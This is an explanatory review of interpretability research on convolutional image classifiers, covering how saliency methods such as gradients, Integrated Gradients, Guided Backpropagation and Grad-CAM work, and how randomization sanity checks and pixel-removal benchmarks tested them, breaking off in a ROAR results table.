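# Which claims from convolutional-network interpretability survived later scrutiny

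## Convolutional networks and the claims made about their insides

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes an image and gives a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "husky" or "fire engine". The scores depend on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Training changes the weights little by little until the scores match the labels on a large collection of photographs. Such networks had existed since around 1990, but they became the standard tool for image recognition only after 2012, when AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the yearly ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up.

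It was unclear why convolutional networks did so well. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that there was "little insight into the internal operation and behavior" of these models, and that without such insight, building better ones comes down to trial and error. Research that tries to provide this insight is called interpretability, and from about 2013 to 2021 much of it was about image classifiers.

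### From pixels to a class score

AlexNet receives an image as a block of numbers, 227 pixels wide and 227 high, with three color values per pixel. *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, from Stanford's CS231n course notes, explains how the first layer processes it. The layer has 96 filters, each consisting of an 11 × 11 × 3 block of weights and a constant called the bias. The program places a filter over a corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds the products and the bias. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the weights. The program then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation.

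Each filter is applied at (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions across and 55 down, producing a 55 × 55 grid of numbers called its activation map. The filter uses the same weights at every position because an edge worth detecting in one corner is probably worth detecting in another. Sharing weights also means the layer has only 34,944 adjustable numbers, instead of the more than 105 million it would need with separate weights for each position.

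In a convolutional layer, the map from one filter is called a channel, or unit. The literature uses "neuron" inconsistently. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) defines a neuron as a single position within a channel, while *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the whole channel.

Next comes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. For AlexNet's first layer, the activation of one channel at position (x, y) is therefore

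$$a(x,y)=\max\Bigl(0,\; b+\sum_{i,j,c} w_{i,j,c}\, I_{4x+i,\;4y+j,\;c}\Bigr)$$

where *I* is the image, *w* the filter and *b* the bias. The zeroing matters more than it may seem to, because without it any stack of such layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood and shrinks the maps from 55 × 55 to 27 × 27.

The second layer applies filters to these maps, as the first layer did to the image. Each filter covers a small window but spans the first layer's channels, so a second-layer unit can respond to a combination of features, such as a vertical edge meeting a horizontal one.

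With each layer, a single activation comes to depend on a larger patch of the image, its receptive field. For a network with one path from input to output, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width of that patch as

$$r_0 = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the filter width at layer *l* and $s_i$ the step size at layer *i*. An 11-pixel filter with step 4, followed by pooling over 3 positions, gives 1 + 10 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels.

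That is the patch that *could* matter. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the patch that does, by covering small squares of an image and recording where the activation changed. The gap widens with depth in their AlexNet trained on scenes:

| Stage | Units | Size of each map | Receptive field in theory (pixels) | Measured (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
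| First pooling | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.8 |
| Second pooling | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37.4 |
| Third convolution | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52.1 |
| Fourth convolution | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.0 |
| Last pooling | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72.0 |

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, also describe an effective receptive field smaller than the theoretical one, and add that influence within the field follows a bell curve. Anyone marking the part of a photograph that "activated" a deep unit therefore has to choose between two rather different patches, the theoretical field and the effective one.

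After the last pooling the network strings its 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers into one list. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units follow, in which every unit has a weight for every number in the layer below and position no longer has a grid of its own. The final layer produces one class score per category, often called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

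$$P_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{S_k}}$$

The probability of "husky" can rise merely because the score for "wolf" fell, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses scores rather than probabilities.

The gradient of a score with respect to the input is the other piece of machinery that many interpretability methods share. Take one photograph $I_0$ and ask of each of its 154,587 numbers how fast the husky score would rise if that number went up by a hair. The answers, taken together, are the gradient:

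$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},\qquad S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b \ \text{ near } I_0$$

A single backward pass through the network computes all of them. Training uses the same procedure, backpropagation, to compute how the error depends on the network's weights. Simonyan and colleagues point out that if the score were a plain weighted sum of pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would measure its importance. For a real network, the weighted sum is only an approximation, accurate for images very close to $I_0$. Painting out the husky's head produces an image far from $I_0$, so the gradient may not predict how the score changes.

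### The networks and datasets

A handful of networks and two collections of photographs account for most of the experiments.

- ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, mostly objects and animals, with around a hundred kinds of dog among them.
- Places has photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and streets. The version that Zhou and colleagues used has 2.4 million images in 205 categories.
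- AlexNet (2012) has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.
- VGG-16 (2014), from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, chains sixteen layers of weights one after another, with small 3 × 3 filters in the convolutional ones.
- GoogLeNet (2014), also known as InceptionV1, runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks their outputs.
- ResNet-50 (2015) has fifty layers, with shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers back to its output.

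### Five claims

1. Saliency maps show what a decision rests on. A saliency map gives each pixel a score and displays the scores as a heatmap. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank pixels "based on their influence on the score", and took the size of the gradient as the measure. Read strictly, that is a modest statement about which pixels would move the score most if they changed slightly, though they also expected such pixels to mark the object's location. Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across the image instead and watched the output, "revealing which parts of the scene are important for classification". By the time of Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, the whole family of methods had the reputation of telling a user "why" a network decided as it did. A ranking of pixels by slope does not obviously amount to that.

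2. Synthesized images show what a unit detects. Starting from noise, a program follows the gradient of a unit's activation uphill until it has an image that activates the unit strongly. Simonyan and colleagues did this for whole classes and spoke of "the notion of the class, captured by a ConvNet". According to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert the images show what parts of a network "are looking for". They preferred them to a search through photographs because optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". The announcement, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), spoke of visualizing what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects. The article itself was more guarded: it warned that an optimized image can be genuine and still show one facet of several.

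3. Units become object detectors without object labels. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet on Places, where a photograph carries the label "bedroom" and nothing marks the bed. Object detectors "emerge" all the same, they wrote, in a network that can locate objects "without ever having been explicitly taught the notion of objects". A lot hangs on the word "detector". A smoke alarm that also goes off for toast, and stays silent in half of all fires, does respond to smoke. Most people would want more from a detector, and how much more is a question of precision (how many alarms were fires) and recall (how many fires set off the alarm).

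4. Networks build objects from semantic parts, meaning parts that people have words for. Zeiler and Fergus described a hierarchy with corners in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth and entire objects in the fifth. Google Research told much the same story for GoogLeNet. Olah and colleagues wrote that one can watch a dog head "be assembled from eyes, snout, fur and tongue". It is possible to accept that some units respond to snouts while doubting that recognition of the dog runs through the snout, in its proper place between the eyes. Zhou and colleagues had already warned in 2014 that the parts useful for recognition might differ from the ones with names.

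5. Small circuits can be read from the weights and recur across networks. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, offered three "speculative claims". Features are the fundamental unit of a network and correspond to directions, that is, weighted combinations of the units in a layer. The weights between features form circuits, and "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights". Lastly, "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks"; for this they called their own evidence anecdotal. The bold wording was deliberate. Their model was the biologist Theodor Schwann, who published three claims about cells in 1839, two of which lasted while the third turned out badly wrong.

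### What a test can ask

Leavitt and Morcos worried that pictures make interpretability claims too easy to believe, since a striking graphic makes people feel they understand whether or not it is accurate. They wanted hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and illustrated this with three versions of one claim. The first, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network), is untestable because nobody can say what we would observe if it were false. An experiment could refute the second, "We should find feature-selective neurons", but finding some proves little. The strong version predicts that switching off units selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the selectivity. It also includes a competing hypothesis, that directions spread over many units matter more, and specifies what result would favor it.

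Later experiments addressed at least five different questions about explanations, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

One way to test an explanation method is to check whether its output depends on the trained weights. An experimenter replaces the weights with random numbers, runs the method again and compares the two explanations. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation that stays the same cannot reflect what the original network learned. Failing this test is strong evidence against any method that is supposed to explain what a network learned. Passing it proves little, because a method that turned the weights into a meaningless scatter of colored dots would always pass.

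One test of a claim about a unit is whether it predicts the unit's behavior on new inputs. If the synthesized image for a unit shows fur, new photographs of fur should activate the unit, and photographs of bare tables should not. Precision and recall measure this for a supposed object detector.

Researchers can test a claim about a component by changing that component and checking whether the network's behavior changes. They might erase a patch of pixels, ablate (switch off) a unit or edit a weight. Olah and colleagues considered circuits falsifiable for this reason, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do. But interventions also have side effects. A photograph with a patch blacked out is unlike anything in the training set, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that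 it is hard to tell whether the score fell because important content was removed or because the image became strange.

Wang and colleagues list the lack of any ground truth among the field's chief problems, because nobody has the correct heatmap for a real photograph. Experimenters can get around this by building a case with a known answer. They stamp a small mark on every training image of one category, confirm that the network has come to rely on the mark, and check whether the explanation points to it. Planted causes tend to be simpler than natural ones, though, so a method that finds them may not find natural ones.

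Experimenters can test an explanation by giving it to people and measuring whether they get better at predicting the network's output or catching its mistakes. Asking people whether they like the explanation is a much weaker test. Wang and colleagues give the example of a heatmap for "bullmastiff" that highlights features common to all dogs. A rater who does not know the breeds may rate it highly, even though it omits the features that distinguish a bullmastiff from other dogs.

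The answers can differ because each question concerns a different link between the network, the explanation and the reader. Suppose a network labels a husky "wolf" because of the snow behind it. Some heatmap methods partly reproduce the input image, so they will highlight the animal. Wang and colleagues use this case to show how a heatmap can outline the object as a person would and still miss the cause of the error. Such a map looks right but lacks faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the network computes.

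A unit that responds to nearly every dog and to little else predicts the presence of dogs well, yet ablating it may change nothing if a dozen other units carry the same information. Another unit may also respond to grass and collars, which makes "dog detector" a poor description of it even if ablating it severely impairs the recognition of dogs.

Leavitt and Morcos use an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a hypothetical unit's activation measures how probable an image is as a sample of random static. The single most probable image is a flat gray square, so optimization will produce one, although almost every actual sample is speckled. The gray square depends on the weights and activates the unit, but anyone who relied on it to guess which images the unit responds to would never think of static.

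## Saliency maps and the randomization tests

Every method in this section produces a heatmap for one image and one class score, starting from the gradient of that score. The methods differ in how they modify the gradient as they propagate it back to the pixels. These implementation differences determined which methods failed the first serious test of whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned.

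### How the methods compute a map

Write *S* for the score of the chosen class and *x* for the image, taken as a long list of numbers. The plain gradient is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The entries of a gradient saliency map are positive where brightening the pixel slightly would raise the score and negative where it would lower it, but many displays omit the sign. The maps tend to be noisy.

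Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel value itself (⊙ means entry by entry):

$$E(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

If the score were a weighted sum of pixels, this product would be each pixel's exact contribution to it. A black pixel has the value zero, so its product is zero for any network.

Both methods have trouble with saturation. Suppose a score rises with a pixel's value until the value reaches 1, and stays flat from there on. At a value of 2 the gradient is zero and the pixel gets no credit, although the score would fall if the pixel went black. Integrated Gradients gets around this by looking at the whole way from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually black, to the real one:

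$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\bigl(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\bigr)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a program makes a series of images that fade in from black, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. For the saturated pixel, the gradient is 1 in the first half of the series and 0 in the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the pixel's difference from the baseline, 2, gives 1, the amount the pixel actually added. The scores of all pixels always add up to the class score of the image minus that of the baseline.

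SmoothGrad is a remedy for noise, and works on top of any of the other methods. It adds random static to the image, computes a map, repeats this *N* times with fresh static and averages:

$$E_{\text{smooth}}(x)=\frac{E(x+g_1)+E(x+g_2)+\dots+E(x+g_N)}{N}$$

Each *g* is one sample of static, with values from a bell curve centered on zero.

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU that was active on the way forward lets the signal from the layer above through, and a ReLU that output zero blocks it. Guided Backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative. With $f^l$ for the ReLU's output, $R^{l+1}$ for the signal from above and 𝟙 for "1 if true, 0 if not", the rule is

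$$R^{l}=\mathbb{1}[f^{l}>0]\;\mathbb{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;R^{l+1}$$

The resulting maps are sharp and clean, but they are no longer the gradient of the score. DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus used to project activations back to the pixels, is closely related. It also blocks negative signals, but ignores whether the ReLU was active.

Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer. Let $A^k$ be the activation map of channel *k* in that layer, with *Z* positions. Then

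$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad E_{\text{CAM}}=\text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

The first formula gives each channel a weight, the average effect of its activations on the class score. The second uses those weights to sum the channels' maps, then sets negative totals to zero. Grad-CAM then enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the photograph. For finer detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged grid by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

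### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Researchers had often designed these methods with visual appeal as a guide. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) suspected that it was a poor one, and in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* they proposed two tests. The first compares a trained network's saliency maps with those from the same network with random weights. The second compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels.

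For the first test they mainly used Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. They replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers and computed new maps, then did the same to the next block of layers, continuing down to the input in 17 steps. They called this cascading randomization. In a second version they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. They repeated both versions on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

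To compare two maps they used four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute values. It ranks the pixels of each map by the size of their scores and compares the rankings: 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation, −1 for the reverse order.
- The same correlation with the signs left on.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows.
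- The correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients, a summary of which way the edges run in each part of the picture.

To see what these measures give for unrelated pictures, they also compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with random static. All four measures gave values below 0.002.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed: their maps changed as the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed "no change regardless of model degradation", and randomizing one layer at a time gave the same result. Adebayo and colleagues also took a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and made Guided Backpropagation maps of one X-ray, first with the trained weights and then with completely random ones. The two maps are practically indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have used the first to check whether the network attends to the right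 bones.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did.

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can do this only by memorizing, and it performs at chance on new images. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's broke up into disconnected patches. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Someone who saw only its map from the network trained on shuffled labels would probably have found it plausible.

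The researchers' explanation was that some saliency methods act much like an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. They showed how this can happen even with the true gradient, using a toy network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. The same ones are active throughout an even patch of sky, so the gradient is constant there. The pattern changes at the outline of a bird, so the outline appears in the map, even with a random filter.

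"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" claims in its abstract that some saliency methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process". It also makes the weaker claim that if a map stays the same when the network's trained weights are randomized, it can't help find a fault in them. Almost all of the later dispute is about the stronger claim.

### Integrated Gradients and the lost signs

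Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird remained recognizable after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The rank correlation between the original maps and those from the randomized network also stayed high when computed on absolute values. When the signs were kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

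An image of four pixels is enough to show how both can be true.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient times input, random | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

Without their signs, the two products are (0, 0, 3, 2) and (0, 0, 2, 1). Both rank pixel 3 first, pixel 4 second and the two black pixels tied for last, so the rank correlation is 1. With the signs included, pixel 3 goes from the highest score to the lowest, pixel 4 does the reverse, and the correlation is −1. A heatmap of absolute values therefore shows perfect agreement between two networks that disagree about both non-black pixels.

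The agreement comes entirely from the input. Without the multiplication, the absolute gradients are (2, 1, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 2, 1), and their rank correlation is 0. (In a real image the random signs agree about as often as they disagree, which is why Adebayo and colleagues found signed correlations near 0 rather than −1.)

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had raised this objection in *A Note About* against an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and others. They blamed the apparent insensitivity on two choices in the analysis. One was taking absolute values, and the other concerned black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels all score exactly zero in any network. Shared zeros raise the rank correlation. For two lists of 784 random positive numbers, one for each pixel in an MNIST image, it exceeds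 0.8 once half of the entries are zero in both. The later paper's comparison with random static could not have revealed this effect, because static has no large block of exact zeros.

Sundararajan and Taly found that the correlation of absolute values, counting only the pixels that are not black, dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was random and leveled off around 0.4. That is about as low as it could be expected to go, since two maps made by multiplying the same digit by two unrelated lists of random numbers correlate at 0.424 on average because they share the digit. With the signs kept and all pixels included, the correlation fell to 0. When positive and negative scores had separate colors, the maps also looked different. The trained network's scores covered whole strokes of a digit, while those of the randomized networks were broken up.

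Integrated Gradients scores therefore do depend on the weights, and the method's failure on the randomization test came from a common way of displaying them. Sundararajan and Taly noted that they had not shown such methods to be trustworthy. They tested one method on one dataset. Ordinary photographs also have few pixels that are exactly black, so shared zeros cannot explain why the junco stayed visible.

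Multiplying by the input's difference from a baseline, $(x-\bar{x})$, can keep a saliency map looking similar after the network's weights are randomized. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the cascading test on an Inception network, using Integrated Gradients with and without this factor. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onward, and their SSIM with the original was about half that of the usual version. The sample was small, at most ten images. For a text classifier, the maps from both versions changed, because each word's score is the sum of the scores for the many numbers that encode it, and positive and negative scores tend to cancel.

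Multiplying by the input makes sense in a plain weighted sum, where it turns each weight into a contribution and a black pixel contributes nothing. But it also puts a picture of the bird into every map, and viewers are likely to mistake that picture for something the network found. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at the map with and without the multiplication.

### Guided Backpropagation as image recovery

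Changing how its maps are displayed does not make Guided Backpropagation pass the randomization tests, because in a network with random weights the method approximately returns the input image. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved this in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*.

Their starting point is a small network: one convolutional layer with *N* filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that outputs the class scores. All weights come from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *c*. Consider one patch of the image, written as a list of numbers *y*. Going backward from a class score, the patch receives a sum over the filters $w_i$:

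$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(V_i)\,w_i\,\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]$$

Here $V_i$ is the weight from filter *i* at this patch to the class score. The last factor is the forward ReLU, which keeps only the filters that responded to the patch. The methods differ in the function *h*, which is $h(V)=V$ for the plain gradient and $h(V)=\max(V,0)$ for Guided Backpropagation.

With many filters the sum comes close to *N* times its average, and because the two layers have independent weights, the average is a product of two parts. The part that involves the filters is the same for both methods. It is the average of all random filters that respond to the patch, and it has a simple geometry. Let the patch be an arrow pointing north. The filters that respond to it are the random arrows with some northward component. For every one that leans east, another is equally likely to lean west, so the sideways parts cancel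 and the average points due north. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w\,\mathbb{1}[w\cdot y>0]\bigr]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The average of the responding filters is therefore a scaled copy of the patch. For the plain gradient, the other factor in the product is the average of $V$, which is zero, so the copy vanishes and only noise remains. For Guided Backpropagation, that factor is the average of $\max(V,0)$, which is positive, so the copy remains. If the overlapping patches have roughly equal strength, they add up to the image, regardless of the chosen class.

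The recovered image is close to the original when filters are small and numerous. Nie and colleagues calculate that for 3 × 3 filters on a color image, around a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Recovery is poor in a fully connected network, where each unit covers the whole image. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a shrunken image, the result looked worse than in a convolutional network with 64 filters. DeconvNet produces noise in the simple network, but it too recovers the image once max pooling is added, because pooling mostly passes on the units that were active and so replaces the ReLU check that DeconvNet omits.

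In trained networks, the filters are no longer spread evenly in all directions, so a patch that hardly any filter responds to drops out of the copy. With a random VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of a photograph of a tabby cat, but with the trained network it left out part of the background. The researchers therefore describe the recovery in trained networks as partial. The missing background is some trace of training, which conflicts with the strong claim of Adebayo and colleagues.

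The trace that Guided Backpropagation produces has little to do with the network's decision, however. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 but put random weights in the fully connected ones, the map was almost the same as for the fully trained network. They also computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The two maps differed much more for the plain gradient than for Guided Backpropagation, which produces nearly the same map for any class. They then altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a good deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed and still showed a panda, so it didn't reveal the reason for the new label.

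### When both maps are right

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) challenged the inference that a saliency method is faulty if it produces similar maps for trained and random networks. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network responds to whatever is in the image, so a correct map of it may well highlight the digit. A trained network relies on the digit, so a correct map of it does the same. The two maps can therefore be similar because both are correct. Yona and Greenfeld described this as confounding, because the choice of task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the maps. They suspected the same problem with ImageNet, where a typical photograph has one object in the middle.

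They therefore built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network differs from that for a random one. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to distinguish whole digits from halved ones. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition, if any, and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. The last task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the first kind of object determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed all of them. Its map for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while its map for a random network covered both pictures.

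The evidence consists of example maps that readers must judge by eye, and the original test was meant to replace that kind of judgment. But the result fits what Nie and colleagues found. Trained convolutional layers drop some patches from the copy, so a network that has learned to ignore baboons may well drop the patches that show them. The strong claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the network is therefore false as a general claim. Its maps of ordinary single-object photographs still reveal very little about the weights, and they barely change with the class.

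Yona and Greenfeld concluded that if the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass the randomization test on suitable tasks, the test gives no reason to prefer either method. They suggested comparing methods on tasks built to have a known answer, an approach that other researchers have taken much further.

How a saliency method does on randomization tests depends on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) used networks that draw a labeled box around each object in a photograph. They scored how strongly the maps from four methods reacted to randomization: Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, and each of these with SmoothGrad. All four got 7 points on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of Integrated Gradients got 5 and both versions of Guided Backpropagation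 got 1. The scoring was partly subjective and covered only 15 images, but there is a mechanical reason why Guided Backpropagation passes on EfficientDet-D0. The method's special rule applies only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method reduces to the plain gradient.

### What survives randomization from the top

By the early 2020s some researchers were using the test to rank methods, rating a method higher the less its map resembled the original after randomization. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that this ranking conflicted with one based on blurring. They blurred the 30 regions that each map scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell, assuming that a good map finds the regions that matter. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both did better on this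 measure than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. LRP, which several members of the team had helped invent, passes the class score backward and divides it at each unit in proportion to what the inputs contributed.

They put the clash down to two flaws in the randomization test. One is that it rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

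where $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how the two maps vary together, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ how much each varies by itself, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If one map is pure static, $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero and the factor is tiny. Static therefore gets close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like static, so part of the plain gradient's excellent result may come from its noisiness, and the test has no way of separating that part from real dependence on the weights.

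The other flaw is that randomizing from the top leaves a good deal in place. After the first steps of the cascade, the lower layers are still the trained ones. If they do not respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer on top can make the network respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after. Large activations survive as well. Take two groups of units, one with activations at least *K* times as large as the other's, and connect both to a unit above with random weights. Binder and colleagues show that the small group will seldom contribute more than the large one. The chance follows from a Cauchy distribution, and for groups of equal size it comes to

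$$P=\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{K}$$

which is about 3% when *K* is 10. Regions that strongly activated the last trained layer will thus usually dominate a faithful map, whatever random layers sit above it.

In networks such as ResNet, the shortcuts between layers preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores were still clearly correlated with the original scores, because most of the signal had bypassed the randomized layer. An explanation should change little if the network still computes nearly the same thing.

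This helps Guided Backpropagation less than the blurring result suggests. Blurring the main object will lower the confidence of almost any classifier, so a map that only outlined the object would probably do well on that test. Binder and colleagues themselves call that kind of test imperfect, since a half-blurred photograph is an implausible input. They also accept the basic idea of Adebayo and colleagues that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they reject judging a method by how much its map changes. By their account, the randomization test can show whether randomization affects a map, but not which of two methods is better if it affects both.

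### The test in papers of 2026

Eight years after the original tests, Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives each gradient method a one-word result, and two of these differ from what Adebayo and colleagues found. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad pass, and Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet fail. Gradient times input also passes, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that it kept the look of the image, and Grad-CAM gets "partial" where they had given it a pass. Both changes are defensible, given the role of the signs in the first case and the SSIM scores in the second. Elsewhere, Sarpong and Commey write that the result of a sanity check applies to an implementation tested on a dataset, not to a formula, which summarizes the evidence better than their one-word results do.

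Other researchers still run the cascade itself. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward pass as a large set of paths from the class score down to the pixels, each with a probability. This allows a direct comparison between the paths of a trained and a randomized network, without a heatmap. The distance between the two sets of paths rose with the first randomized layer and soon came close to its value for completely random networks. The heatmaps did not show the same pattern. On ViT-B/16, an image classifier with the transformer design of language models, maps from the standard version of the new method kept a rank correlation of about 0.45 with the originals after full randomization, the highest of all the methods compared. From image to image, the change in the paths was almost unrelated to the change in the map, so neither measure could replace the other.

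This adds to the argument of Binder and colleagues, who had explained stable maps by what stays the same inside the network. Here the internal calculation had changed almost completely and the map still looked familiar, so the information must have been lost in the last step, when the method adds up all the paths that end at the same pixel. *Playing the Network Backward* concludes that "the map-level failure stands". It also points out that researchers now use such scores to find circuits in language models and to correct faults in image classifiers, so an insensitive method can do more damage than a misleading picture.

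*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) proposes new saliency methods and compares them with older ones on six measures, none of which is a randomization test. The measures include how much of the map falls on the object and how fast the class score drops when the top-ranked pixels are removed. On VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation, read out at a well-chosen layer, beat Integrated Gradients on all six. A method that mostly redraws the image can be expected to do well when maps are judged against the object's outline. The measures based on the drop in class score also have problems, since a map of random numbers beat Integrated Gradients on one of them.

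## Whether saliency maps reveal what a model relies on

A saliency map can depend on a network's trained weights and still highlight pixels the network does not need. Randomization tests cannot detect this, so researchers turned to stricter tests. They deleted the highlighted pixels, planted causes that a good map should find, compared maps with experts' outlines, and gave maps to people making decisions.

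### Removing pixels and retraining

If a saliency map correctly identifies the pixels that matter, replacing them with gray should reduce the network's accuracy more than replacing others. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They trained a new network on the altered photographs, so that accuracy would not drop merely because the images looked unfamiliar.

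"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested each saliency method by ranking the pixels of every training and test image, replacing the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average color, and training ResNet-50 from scratch on the modified images five times. Because the new network is trained on images containing the filler color, a drop in its accuracy probably means that useful information was removed, not that the filler was unfamiliar. The tests used ImageNet and two smaller collections, one of birds and one of food. The controls, which don't involve the network, removed either random pixels or pixels picked by an edge detector.

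Retraining raised the network's accuracy from 0.5% to 63.5% on ImageNet photographs with 90% of their pixels replaced at random. Accuracy on intact photographs was 76.7%. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet in percent, with lower accuracy indicating a better saliency method.

| Pixels ranked by | 10% replaced | 50% replaced | 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
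| Edge detector | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Plain gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
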